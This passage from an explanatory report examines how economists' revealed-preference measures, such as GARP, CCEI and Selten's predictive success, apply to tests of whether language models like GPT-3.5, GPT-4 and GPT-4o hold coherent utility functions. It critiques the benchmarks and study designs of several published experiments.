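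*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested the mixture hypothesis more generally, using 12 sets of choices among the seven moral principles for each of five models. Its general random utility model allows any mixture of orderings, so it is broader than one set of scores with independent noise. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture. By contrast, the majority choices in 36 sets matched a single ordering, although only eight did so with at least 90% certainty on every pair.

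Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce is also a mixture of orderings, so their model could not have fitted the other 47 sets exactly, however many components it had. This doesn't refute their findings, since the two studies used different models and questions. The general test is also so strict that rates of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.7% would fail it, because the first two require the third to be at least 99.8%.

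Averaging made the same models look much more coherent. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models fitted both a single majority ordering and a mixture of orderings. If every set fits a mixture, the average must too, because an average of mixtures is a mixture. But the average can also fit a mixture when the individual sets don't. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted no mixture in any of its 12 sets, but its average did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the ranking of principles in the averaged choices matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

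## How can consistency and power be combined in one score?

A pass rate is hard to interpret without the area, because random choosers might have passed almost as often. Economists usually combine the two numbers by subtracting the area from the pass rate.

### Pass rate minus area

Reinhard Selten and Krischker introduced this score in 1983 to compare theories about experiments in which players form coalitions and divide money. Each theory predicted a set of possible outcomes. A theory that allows more outcomes will be right more often, so they charged each theory for the size of its set. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, writes the score as

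m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that the theory predicted correctly and a is the share of all possible outcomes that it allowed. In a rationality test, the theory is that the chooser has a utility function, so r is the pass rate and a is the area. Economists usually cite the version that Selten published in 1991, and call the score predictive success. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is zero when real subjects pass exactly as often as uniformly random ones.

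Suppose 95% of subjects pass an easy test with an area of 90%, and 60% pass a strict test with an area of 5%. The easy test scores 0.05 despite its higher pass rate, while the strict test scores 0.55.

The score can be interpreted as a guessing game. Someone sees one set of answers, equally likely to come from a real subject or a random chooser, and guesses "real" if the answers pass and "random" if they fail. The guess is right with probability (1 + m)/2, which is 52.5% for the easy test, barely better than tossing a coin, and 77.5% for the strict one.

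A low score doesn't show that the subjects are incoherent. Suppose a share c of them are coherent and always pass, and the rest choose at random. The pass rate is then c + (1 − c)a, so

m = c(1 − a).

The score is the share of coherent subjects multiplied by the test's power. On these assumptions, 50% of subjects are coherent in the easy test and 58% in the strict one, so the scores differ mainly because the tests differ in power. The 50% estimate is fragile, though. It would have been 30% if the pass rate on the easy test had been 93% instead of 95%. The same two-point drop in the strict test would have lowered its estimate from 58% to 56%.

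### Why subtract instead of dividing?

Selten compared r − a with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). He asked which theory would get the highest score on each measure if we knew how likely every outcome was. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) summarises the answers. With r − a, the best theory allows every outcome that is more likely than average. With r/a, it allows only the single most likely outcome. With (r − a)/(1 − a), it allows everything except the least likely outcome.

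For example, the smallest forced-choice test has three options and eight possible patterns of answers. Suppose 21% of subjects follow one ranking, 15% follow each of the other five, and the two cycles account for 3% and 1%.

| Theory | r | a | r − a | r/a | (r − a)/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the most popular ranking | 21% | 12.5% | 0.085 | **1.68** | 0.10 |
| Everyone has some ranking | 96% | 75% | **0.21** | 1.28 | 0.84 |
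| Anything except the rarer cycle | 99% | 87.5% | 0.115 | 1.13 | **0.92** |

Subtraction selects transitivity. Division selects a theory that is wrong about 79% of subjects, and the remaining measure selects one that permits a cycle.

Division can also produce a high score when almost every model fails. If one model in a hundred passes the ten-option test, where random choices pass about once in ten million attempts, r/a is nearly 100,000, while the difference, r − a, is 0.01. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), which reports both measures for its experiments, likewise observes that the difference tends to favour models that explain more of the data.

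Selten also derived the formula from axioms, which Cueva lists:

1. The score rises with the pass rate.
2. It falls as the area grows.
3. It changes continuously.
4. Comparisons between two theories depend only on the difference in their pass rates and the difference in their areas.
5. A theory that allows everything scores the same as one that allows nothing.
6. The score for a pooled sample is the weighted average of the scores for its parts.

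Selten proved that any measure satisfying the first five axioms ranks theories in the same order as r − a. Axioms 1, 2, 5 and 6 determine the measure itself, apart from its zero point and unit. Axiom 6 makes the score linear, so it equals a constant plus αr − βa. A theory that allows everything has r = a = 1, and one that allows nothing has r = a = 0. Axiom 5 requires these two theories to have the same score, so α = β.

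Axioms 4 and 6 largely determine the formula, and a researcher could reasonably reject them. They imply that cutting the area from 90% to 81% should count as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, although the second change makes a pass ten times rarer among random choosers. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that other axioms would produce other formulas.

### What the score did to consumer theory

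Axiom 6 is useful when every household faces different prices and so has its own area. A household that passes on budgets with an area of 0.9 scores 0.1, and one that fails on the same budgets scores −0.9. The survey's score is the average of the household scores.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, brought Selten's score into the study of consumer demand. They defined the area as the share of all possible ways of spending the budgets that satisfy GARP, and applied the score to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers covering a broad range of goods. They conclude that the approach can lead economists "radically to reassess" how well the theory performs. According to *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015), they found that GARP restricted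 behaviour very little in their data, so passing was only weak evidence that the households maximised utility.

The broad range of goods may be part of the problem. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) prove that the area of GARP approaches 100% as the number of goods grows, if the number of observations is fixed and relative prices keep varying within limits. In their example with two budgets, the area is about 82% with two goods and 95% with three. A contradiction requires at least one bundle concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap in another period, and a random chooser with many goods usually spreads its spending too thinly to produce one.

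Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with price variation based on American grocery purchases. With 24 goods and ten observations, the area was 99.96%, so the score could not have exceeded 0.0004 even if every household had passed. More observations helped only a little, as the area still reached 95% at 20 goods with 50 observations.

Stronger assumptions helped more. Crawford and Tian divided the 24 goods into six groups of four and assumed that preferences within each group don't depend on purchases outside it. This cut the area to 7% or less, which makes a score above 0.9 possible. As with the Australian meat data, though, a failure may mean only that the extra assumption is false.

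A low score can result from a permissive theory as well as from weak data. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) used the score to compare several alternatives to standard rational choice. One theory permitted every possible pattern of choices, so all subjects passed and it scored exactly zero. The original version of another theory scored close to zero, so it was almost indistinguishable from random choice.

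### Volumes and Bayes factors

Mathematical psychologists often test choice rates instead of single answers, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober did with their mixture condition. Three options give three choice rates, one for each pair. Each rate is between 0 and 1, so every combination of rates is a point in a cube. The counterpart of the area is then a volume, the share of the cube that satisfies the condition.

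| Condition | Volume with three options | Highest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices form no cycle | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Some mixture of orderings fits the rates | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 1/4 | 4 |

The part of the cube that mixtures can reach is called the linear order polytope, a term also used in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016). The conditions become stricter as options are added, but at very different rates. With five options, the majority condition covers 11.7% of the cube's volume, while strong stochastic transitivity covers about 0.0025% (1 in 40,320).

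The table's last column comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so it shows how much the data should change the odds between the two. Suppose a researcher compares a condition with the hypothesis that any rates are possible, and treats all the rates that each hypothesis allows as equally likely in advance. The Bayes factor is then

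P(condition holds | data) / volume,

where the top line is calculated under the unrestricted hypothesis. Before any data arrive, the probability that the condition holds equals its volume, so the factor is 1. As the data make the condition certain, the factor rises to 1/volume.

The Bayes factor resembles r/a more than the Selten score, r − a, and can favor a different test. Cutting the area from 5% to 0.01% adds less than 0.05 to the highest possible Selten score but raises the highest possible Bayes factor from 20 to 10,000. The Bayes factor is the more natural measure for judging a single model because it multiplies the prior odds that the model is coherent. The Selten score is more useful for judging how well a theory describes a population, since in it a few passes on very demanding tests can't make up for many failures.

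The Bayes factor also has a benchmark problem, because its unrestricted hypothesis is a chooser whose rates could be anything, not a coin flipper. A coin flipper's rates are all 50%, which is well inside the region that mixtures can produce. With enough data, a coin flipper would get the highest possible Bayes factor for the mixture condition, 1.5.

Einsiedler (2026) raises a different concern in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*: a Bayesian comparison combines fit and strictness into one number and requires a full probability model of the outcomes. The result also depends on how likely the researcher thought each possible rate was before seeing the data.

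Cueva avoids such prior probabilities by treating a theory as a method of compressing data. The five-option test has 1,024 possible patterns, so it takes 10 bits to record one. If the theory is right that the answers form a ranking, there are only 120 possibilities, which take about 6.9 bits. Cueva's formula adds another 10 bits whenever the theory is wrong. The score is the share of bits saved:

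g = r − log Ã / log I.

Here I is the number of possible patterns, and Ã is the number the theory allows plus a small correction for misses. In the five-option test, Ã is 120.9.

If 90% of answer sets pass, Cueva's score is 0.21 and Selten's is 0.78. If 60% pass, Cueva's is −0.09, while Selten's is still 0.48. In the second case, the subjects pass far more often than random choosers would, but assuming that they have rankings makes their answers longer to describe. Cueva found the same disagreement in real data from a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where the best all-or-nothing theory had positive predictive success but failed to compress the data. Versions of these theories that allowed for random errors did compress it.

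### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's score also treats a near miss as a complete failure. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, instead measure how closely a theory fits. They use two numbers. Completeness is

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error),

where the naive error comes from a simple baseline, such as predicting that every option is equally popular. A theory with a completeness of 1 predicts as well as anything could, and one with a completeness of 0 does no better than the baseline.

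To measure restrictiveness, they generate many hypothetical data sets at random, fit the theory to each, and divide the theory's error by the error of the naive baseline. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is near 0 if the theory can fit almost anything and near 1 if the theory fits barely better than the baseline.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. The model has only three adjustable parameters, and it was nearly complete on real data. But it also fitted the hypothetical data quite well, so some of its success came from its flexibility.

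These measures would disagree with Selten's score in several situations, such as when a test finds many small violations. In Sippel's simulations, almost 90% of random data sets passed GARP with a 5% tolerance. GARP would therefore count as permissive on those budgets under a measure based on approximate fit, even if most random choosers failed the exact test.

Einsiedler considers Selten's measure uninformative for theories that make exact predictions, because it assigns them all the same maximum strictness. Suppose a theory says that a chooser always spends the same share of its points on meat. With two tasks, the possible pairs of shares fill a square, and the theory allows only the diagonal, which has no area. A model that spends 50% on meat in the first task and 51% in the second fails the test. Its pass rate and the area are both zero, so it gets the same score as a random chooser,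 although the theory predicted its behaviour almost perfectly.

Completeness and restrictiveness also remain separate measures. Cueva notes that Fudenberg and colleagues give no rule for choosing between two theories when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. Selten's score always allows a comparison, but only by assuming that one point of pass rate is worth one point of area.

Neither approach solves the problem of systematic incoherence. If a model alternates between an ordering and its reverse, a single noisy ranking can fit its choice rates perfectly, so the ranking's completeness would be 1. Completeness handles the coin flipper better than a loose pass mark would, because the baseline already predicts 50% for every pair. That leaves nothing for a utility function to explain, and the formula gives 0/0.

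Einsiedler suggests making theories stricter by fixing their parameters in advance. With parameter values typical of earlier studies instead of the best fit to new data, expected utility theory kept 85% of its completeness, cumulative prospect theory kept 66%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%. Researchers could do something similar with language models. The claim that a model has *some* ranking of five options allows 120 of the 1,024 patterns. Specifying one particular ranking reduces that to a single pattern, and the area falls from 11.7% to 0.1%.

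### A score for one AI model

The pass rate in Selten's score is the share of subjects who pass, but researchers often want to assess a single model. Chen and colleagues applied the score to GPT-3.5-Turbo by counting its repeated runs as separate observations. They also calculated a graded version, which subtracts the CCEI of simulated random choices from the model's CCEI.

The version below is a new adaptation that economists have not tested. It uses the pass rate across different subjects and replaces the area term with the pass rate of each incoherent benchmark in turn.

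1. Choose a set of domains, such as foods, careers and public policies, each with its own options.
2. Give the model the same kind of test in every domain, and let r be the share it passes.
3. For each benchmark b, calculate the share aᵦ that such a chooser would pass under the same procedure.
4. Report r − aᵦ for each benchmark, alongside the highest score possible, 1 − aᵦ.

The highest possible score is the test's power against that benchmark. Selten's argument for subtraction still applies, because the best theory now allows every pattern the model produces more often than the benchmark does.

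Suppose a test has 40 domains with five options each. The researcher asks about all ten pairs in each domain, repeats every question a large, odd number of times, and takes the majority answer. The model passes in 36 domains, so r is 0.90.

A coin flipper's majority answers are as random as its single answers, so it would pass in 11.7% of domains. The model's score against it is 0.90 − 0.117 = 0.78, out of a maximum of 0.88. Coin flips would produce fewer than five passes on average, and the chance of 36 or more is practically zero, so the model is not flipping coins.

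The 60/40 mixture of orderings described earlier would pass in every domain when judged by its majority answers, so the score against this benchmark is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10.

The test has no power to distinguish a coherent model from the mixture, so this result doesn't mean that the model is less coherent than the mixture. The highest possible score is zero, so the score couldn't have distinguished even a perfectly coherent model from the mixture. The four failures don't help either, since neither should have failed at all.

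The result depends heavily on the number of repetitions. In the table, the mixture's two orderings are exact opposites, and it chooses between them separately for each answer. The table also includes, for comparison, a coherent model that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time by accident.

| Times each question is asked | Mixture passes | Coherent model with 10% slips passes | Score against the mixture if r = 0.90 |
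|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 55% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 18% | 95% | 0.72 |
| 25 | 40% | almost 100% | 0.50 |
| 101 | 88% | almost 100% | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | −0.10 |

With 101 repetitions, the mixture would pass in about 35 of the 40 domains, almost exactly as many as the model passed. With five repetitions, the mixture would pass in about seven, while the coherent but careless model would pass in 38. A few repetitions are enough to keep most slips from causing a failure, but many more would also hide the alternation between value systems.

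### Sampling error and related domains

Forty domains give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If they are a random sample from a much larger set, a 95% confidence interval for 36 passes runs from about 77% to 96%. The score then ranges from 0.65 to 0.84 against coin flips, and from −0.23 to −0.04 against the unlimited-repetition mixture. The benchmark's pass rate adds little uncertainty, since researchers can count the patterns or run more simulations.

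Comparisons between models are less certain. If a second model passes in 32 domains, its score is 0.10 lower, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.08 when the results are independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same domains helps, because the researcher can then look at the domains where only one of them passed.

These calculations also assume that the domains are unrelated. Suppose they consist of eight groups of five, such as five sets of foods and five sets of careers, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 domains then carry as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the standard error of the pass rate rises from 4.7 to 8.2 percentage points. The researcher can allow for this by resampling whole groups when calculating the confidence interval. But if all the domains share a prompt that triggers the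 same bias, no such adjustment will reveal that bias.

A researcher could use 40 prompts about the same five options instead of 40 domains. A model whose ranking changes with the prompt would pass all 40 tests unless the researcher required the same ranking throughout. If the model picks a ranking at random for each prompt, it would fail that requirement within two prompts 119 times out of 120.

### Which benchmarks belong in the score?

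Crawford and De Rock observe that there are many alternatives to rational choice but no obvious benchmark. Fudenberg and colleagues face the same problem when they choose a distribution for generating hypothetical data. They compare this to choosing the alternative hypothesis in a power calculation, which depends on intuition and prior knowledge, and suggest trying several distributions.

Adding benchmark choosers without limit would make the score useless. For any test, one can define a chooser that answers every question on the test coherently and all other questions at random. That chooser passes, so no model can score above zero against it. A researcher should therefore include only choosers that models are known to resemble, such as those that favour the first option or the longer description, and should fix the list before seeing the answers.

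The scores should also stay separate. The model's answers are overwhelming evidence against coin flipping (0.78) but no evidence against the mixture (−0.10). Averaging the two scores gives 0.34, which wrongly suggests moderate evidence of coherence.

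## What do budget-choice tests of language models show?

GPT-3.5-Turbo passed its budget test more reliably than people did. In Chen and colleagues' main condition, 81 to 95 of the 100 runs in each version satisfied GARP exactly, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997. The researchers also gave the same kinds of tasks to 347 Americans, whose averages were a little lower.

The scores fell when the researchers changed the format. One variation kept the budgets the same but stated prices as points per unit ("1.25 points buy 1 kg") instead of units per point ("1 point buys 0.8 kg"). In another, the model chose one of eleven bundles on the budget line instead of dividing the points itself.

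| Version | Runs satisfying GARP | Mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI | Mean CCEI, points per unit | Mean CCEI, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 89% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 81% | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92% | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test was demanding by the usual standard. When Chen and colleagues simulated subjects who chose uniformly at random, 99.9% violated GARP, so a pass raises the odds that a subject is coherent rather than choosing at random by a factor of about 1,000. GPT's predictive success was between 0.81 and 0.95, compared with 0.43 to 0.79 for people. The random subjects' average CCEI was about 0.72, slightly above GPT's score of 0.698 when it was sharing money and prices were given in points per unit.

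Chen and colleagues also built synthetic subjects by mixing choices from different runs of GPT. Only 8% of these violated GARP in the risk version, 26% in the time and sharing versions, and 9% in the food version. When they mixed choices from different people, at least 95% of the synthetic subjects violated it, so the budgets were not too easy. The GPT figures are low because the runs were so alike that mixing them changed little. The 100 runs are therefore closer to one subject tested 100 times than to 100 subjects, and GPT was clearly not adopting new preferences in each run.

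### A rule that always passes

Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the choices in each version. Its two parameters are α, the weight on one of the two goods, and ρ, which measures how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other when prices change. The estimates for people varied between versions, while for GPT, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four.

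If both parameters are exactly 0.5, the best choice follows a simple rule. Suppose a point buys M units of the first good or N units of the second. The chooser then spends

100 × M / (M + N)

points on the first good and the rest on the second. If a point buys 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes, it spends 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes. In other words, it splits the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt.

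A model could follow this rule without any preference between meat and tomatoes, or between itself and a stranger. It would still satisfy GARP at any prices, because its choices maximise the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, so the test has no power against it. In the risk version, where GPT passed 95% of the time, its score is 0.95 against random choice but −0.05 against the proportional rule.

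The estimates could also mean that GPT values both goods equally and likes some balance between them, though it would be a coincidence if the same balance suited food, investments, gifts and delayed payments. Chen and colleagues also told the model to play roles such as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. None of these roles significantly changed the estimates, as we would expect if the answers depended only on the printed numbers.

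A still simpler rule, spending a fixed share of the budget on each good whatever the prices, also always satisfies GARP. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, because they worried that its choices might just cluster in certain areas. This check can't detect fixed shares, because a model that always spends 70 points on meat gets less meat when meat is expensive and so would get a perfect result. The fitted parameters are more useful, because fixed shares imply a ρ of 0, well below the estimates for GPT.

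### What the change of format reveals

Stating the same prices in a different format should not change what a chooser with stable preferences over the goods buys, but it reverses how the proportional rule splits the points. If the prompt says that meat costs 1.25 points per kilogram and tomatoes cost 5, splitting the points in proportion to these numbers puts 20 on meat and 80 on tomatoes. That buys 16 kg of each, whereas the same rule bought 64 kg of meat and 4 kg of tomatoes in the original format.

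Always buying equal quantities also satisfies GARP, so the model could have passed in both formats while making different choices from the same budgets. In the risk and time versions, GPT's relative quantities became almost unrelated to relative prices, as they would be if it always bought equal quantities. But its CCEI also fell, so it didn't follow this rule consistently.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT defaulted to a 50–50 split because the phrase "50–50" is common in its training text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would have had a CCEI of 1. Arithmetic errors may have contributed, although GPT correctly answered practice questions about what an allocation would pay.

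In some practice answers, which are only single examples, GPT expressed different values about the same decision when the format changed. With prices in points per dollar, it said it would keep everything because that benefited it most. With two options from the same budget, it chose $40 for itself and $10 for the other person over $72 and $2, citing fairness and equality.

The eleven options ran in order from spending everything on one good to spending everything on the other, so a model that always picked the first option would have passed GARP. GPT seems to have switched between the two ends, which hurts consistency more. Suppose a model invests everything in asset A when A returns 50 cents a point and B returns 90, then everything in B when the returns are swapped. The bundle it chose in each task would have cost only 56 of the 100 points in the other, so the CCEI is at most 0.56.

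GPT's average CCEI across the four versions fell by about 0.15 both when prices were in points per unit and when there were eleven options. People were less sensitive to these changes, and their average fell by 0.03 and 0.01 respectively.

### GPT-4 as an investor and an adviser

In *Learning to be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave the risk task to GPT-4. The model acted as a human investor in 300 runs and recommended investments to a customer in 100 others. Its average CCEI was 0.998 as an investor and 1.000 as an adviser.

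All the runs used the same 25 budgets. When GPT-4 acted as an investor, each prompt included its earlier answers, so it could stay consistent by imitating them. Even so, at least half of these runs violated GARP slightly, with a CCEI of about 0.997.

Kim and colleagues point out that someone can have a CCEI of 1 and still make obvious mistakes. For example, suppose an investor has an equal chance of receiving the return from asset A or asset B, and always puts 70 points in A and 30 in B. These choices never violate GARP. But if A returns 50 cents a point and B returns 80, the investor gets either $35 or $24. Putting 48 points in A and about 44 in B would have offered the same two amounts with the same chances, and left about 8 points to spare.

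Expected utility rules out such mistakes, so Kim and colleagues also measured how far the choices departed from it. On their index, where zero means no departure, GPT-4 averaged 0.11 as an investor and people averaged 3.0. GPT-4's low score is evidence against a fixed 70–30 split, but not against splitting points in proportion to returns, since that rule maximises expected utility for an investor who values money by its square root. GPT-4's choices were close to this rule but not identical. In one sample answer, it invested 60 points in an asset that returned 83 cents a point and 40 in one that returned 44 cents, while the rule would have given 65 and 35.

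As an adviser, one model can also act on many utility functions. Kim and colleagues simulated customers with known attitudes to risk and gave GPT-4 tables of their choices. When GPT-4 had seen only one choice, its recommendations were unrelated to the customer's attitude. When it had seen ten or more, it recommended safer investments to more cautious customers, and the relationship grew stronger with more data.

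GPT-4 could also imitate a person's mistakes. One real subject had made choices that were worse than an available alternative whatever one's attitude to risk, and GPT-4's recommendations to that subject had the same flaw.

An adviser should adapt to the customer, so none of this is incoherent. But a GARP test on the recommendations for one customer would measure how consistently GPT-4 followed a single utility function for that customer. The prompt supplies much of that function, so a pass wouldn't show that GPT-4 has a utility function of its own.

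Assigning a model a role can also make its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen found in *Economic Rationality Under Specialization* (2025) that models complied with GARP substantially less when given expert roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert. The demographic roles that Chen and colleagues used did not have this effect, so a model that passes in one role may fail in another.

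### Moral questions with a hundred options

Seror's study of 39 models, run in October 2024, used a much harder format. The models answered five questions on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. There are 7,776 ways to answer all five. In each of 160 rounds, Seror restricted the answers with an equation such as

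2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12,

where q₁ is the answer to the first question, and so on. This works like a budget of 12 points in which agreeing with the first statement costs twice as much as agreeing with the others. The rounds varied which question cost double and whether points bought agreement or disagreement on each question.

Each equation has 521 solutions. Seror drew 100 of them at random, showed them to the models as numbered options, and told the models to reply with the number of the option that best fitted their preferences.

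Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level when Seror compared their CCEI with that of the random data sets described earlier. If all 39 had chosen at random and independently, the chance of seven or more passes would be about 0.3%. Two of the seven, versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, also passed at the 1% level. That alone would be weak evidence against random choice, since at least two of 39 random models would pass at that level about 6% of the time.

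No model satisfied GARP exactly, and the lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333. To remove that model's contradictions, a researcher would have to shrink the 12-point budget to 4 points. The model passed only because at least 95% of the random data sets used for comparison scored lower.

A coherent model could also get a low CCEI, though. The analysis treats each chosen option as better than every cheaper set of answers, including those that weren't on the list. But a coherent model's favourite among the 521 solutions would be missing from the list about four times out of five. The model would then have to choose another, and the analysis could wrongly count that choice as a contradiction. Seror recognises that the lists can force violations, and therefore compares the models with random choice instead of requiring a perfect score. This comparison corrects for the difficulty of the lists,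 but it doesn't show what a coherent model would score on them. Without that benchmark, we can't tell how many of the 32 models that failed at the 5% level were incoherent.

### Why always choosing "Option 1" counts as random

Several of the models Seror tested picked "Option 1" in every round. Each list was a fresh random draw, so the first option was a random set of answers, and picking it every time, though perfectly regular, produces the same kind of data as choosing at random. Such a model has only about a 5% chance of passing at the 5% level, so Seror's design has about 95% power against a habit that the ordered list of eleven bundles could never have detected.

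A few models commented on their choices despite instructions not to. In one round, a Mistral model wrote that its answer was a random selection because it had no personal preferences. In another, it wrote that its answer assumed the user shared its moral values.

Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers from its 160 choices. The estimates ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the neutral midpoint of 2.5. He takes this to mean that the models largely share moderate moral views, but random choices would also average about 2.5 on every question. The smallest of the seven models, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 0 to all five questions when Seror let it choose freely, but its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8. He suggests that the model may have censored its direct answers. Alternatively, many of its later choices may have been close to random, which would have pulled the estimates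 towards the middle.

### How both results can be right

Models can score near-perfectly in one design and near-randomly in another because the two kinds of test require different skills. To divide 100 points between two goods, a model needs only a rule for turning two numbers into a split, and several simple rules satisfy GARP automatically. The models in Seror's test had to compare 100 options, each with five numbers, and a shortcut based on position made their answers random.

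GPT-3.5-Turbo's average CCEI in the food version fell from 0.999 to 0.780 when it had to choose from a list of eleven bundles. The model and the type of budget were the same, so the drop can't reflect a difference between a model that has a utility function and one that doesn't.

The scores also aren't directly comparable. On Chen and colleagues' budgets, random choice had an average CCEI of about 0.72, so 0.333 would have been a very poor score. On Seror's lists, the same score beat almost all random data. One version of GPT-4 had an average CCEI of 0.998 in Kim and colleagues' investment task, and another passed Seror's test at the 5% level without satisfying GARP. Both results are compatible with a model that divides points very consistently but has weak or unevenly applied preferences about moral questions.

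Chen, Kim and Seror all tested models that were available by October 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A newer model would probably make fewer arithmetic errors and compare long lists more accurately. These improvements could raise its score on the two-good budgets even if it only split points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt.

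## What do pairwise choices between outcomes show?

A model that divides points between meat and tomatoes may only be following a rule about numbers. *Utility Engineering* instead tested whether models rank states of the world in general, and it provides the most direct evidence that they have utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues released the first version in February 2025. A later, fuller version for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds a comparison with coin flips.

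### How the study estimated utilities

The study covered 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair they tested, the researchers collected 20 answers, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

The prompt presented the options as observations about the state of the world, and the model chose which implied state it would prefer. The prompt did not specify the rest of the world. For example, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may assign little utility to the observation that cancer has been cured if it already believes this. Utilities from different models are therefore not perfectly comparable.

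The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which is the random utility model with bell-curve noise described earlier. With a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 values to fit. The researchers used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and selected them as follows:

1. Ask about 500 random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appears in two of them.
2. Fit the means and standard deviations.
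3. Among the remaining pairs, find those in the lowest 10% for the difference in fitted means and the lowest 20% for how often their outcomes have already appeared.
4. Ask about up to 500 of these, and relax the limits or add random pairs if too few qualify.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Mazeika and colleagues say this gives more accurate utilities than the same number of random pairs. They tested the fit on separate pairs drawn at random.

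They report three main measures. Average confidence, a proxy for completeness, is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over pairs. Cycle probability is the chance that a sampled triple of outcomes forms a preference cycle. Held-out accuracy is how often the fitted utilities predict which outcome the model favoured in pairs not used to fit them.

Confidence and accuracy rose with scale, and the cycle probability fell. The study measures scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation with that score was 0.87 for confidence, 0.76 for accuracy and −0.79 for the logarithm of the cycle probability. The study reports that the cycle probability fell below 1% for the largest models.

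The first two rows of this table show the study's figures for GPT-4o and for random answers. The other rows are calculations for choosers the study did not test. These calculations assume 20 answers per pair and break ties at random.

| Chooser | Average confidence | Cyclic triples | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| Random answers | 58.7% | 33% | 50.3% |
| Fixed but arbitrary answer to each pair | 100% | 25% | 50% |
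| Longer description | 100% | 0% | almost 100% |
| Always "A" | 50% | all ties | depends on how ties count |
| Two opposite orderings, 60/40 | 62% | 15% | at most 81% |
| Two opposite orderings, 90/10 | 90% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

GPT-4o is far from random on all three measures, but a model that always picks the longer description would score better on each of them. A model that goes against its own ranking in a random 10% of its answers would also score better on two of the measures, and about the same on the third, confidence.

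### What a low cycle rate rules out

Choosing by coin flip would make 25% of triples cyclic, ten times GPT-4o's rate. The gap is much too large to be luck, so GPT-4o was not choosing at random. It also wasn't giving each pair a fixed but arbitrary answer, because that would produce as many cycles as coin flips.

The study's own figure for random answers is 33%, and it is unclear why this is higher than 25%. Ties may be part of the reason, since 20 coin flips split evenly 18% of the time and a researcher could count a tie as part of a cycle. The paper refers readers to an appendix for how it sampled the triples, but the appendix doesn't explain this in either version. GPT-4o's rate of 2.5% is also above the 1% that the paper reports for the largest models.

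The sampling matters because the researchers did not ask about most pairs. If they had picked 8,965 pairs at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million triples would have had answers for all three pairs. Their procedure favours pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, which tend to be compared with the same other outcomes. At the extreme, if each outcome were compared only with the 36 or so closest to it in the ranking, about 75,000 triples would be complete.

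Adaptive selection therefore creates more opportunities to find a cycle and concentrates them on outcomes where a coherent but noisy model is most likely to produce one. The chooser described earlier picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. With 20 answers per pair, its majority choices form a cycle about 6% of the time, while three outcomes with very different utilities would almost never form one. If the triples came from the pairs the researchers asked about, a cycle rate of 2.5% is compatible with a single noisy ranking.

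The same procedure makes some cycles harder to find. Once the fit puts two outcomes far apart, the researchers rarely ask about that pair, so they could miss a strong preference that contradicts the fitted ranking. The random held-out pairs are a better check for such preferences.

An optional last step could hide cycles by filling in pairs the language model wasn't asked about with the fitted model's own predictions, when these are confident enough. Three predictions from one set of utilities can never form a cycle, so including them would lower the measured rate of cycles whatever the language model's preferences were. The paper doesn't report whether the sampled triples contained any predictions.

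However the researchers drew the triples, the cycle rate has no power against a model that ranks outcomes by the length of their descriptions.

### What held-out accuracy adds

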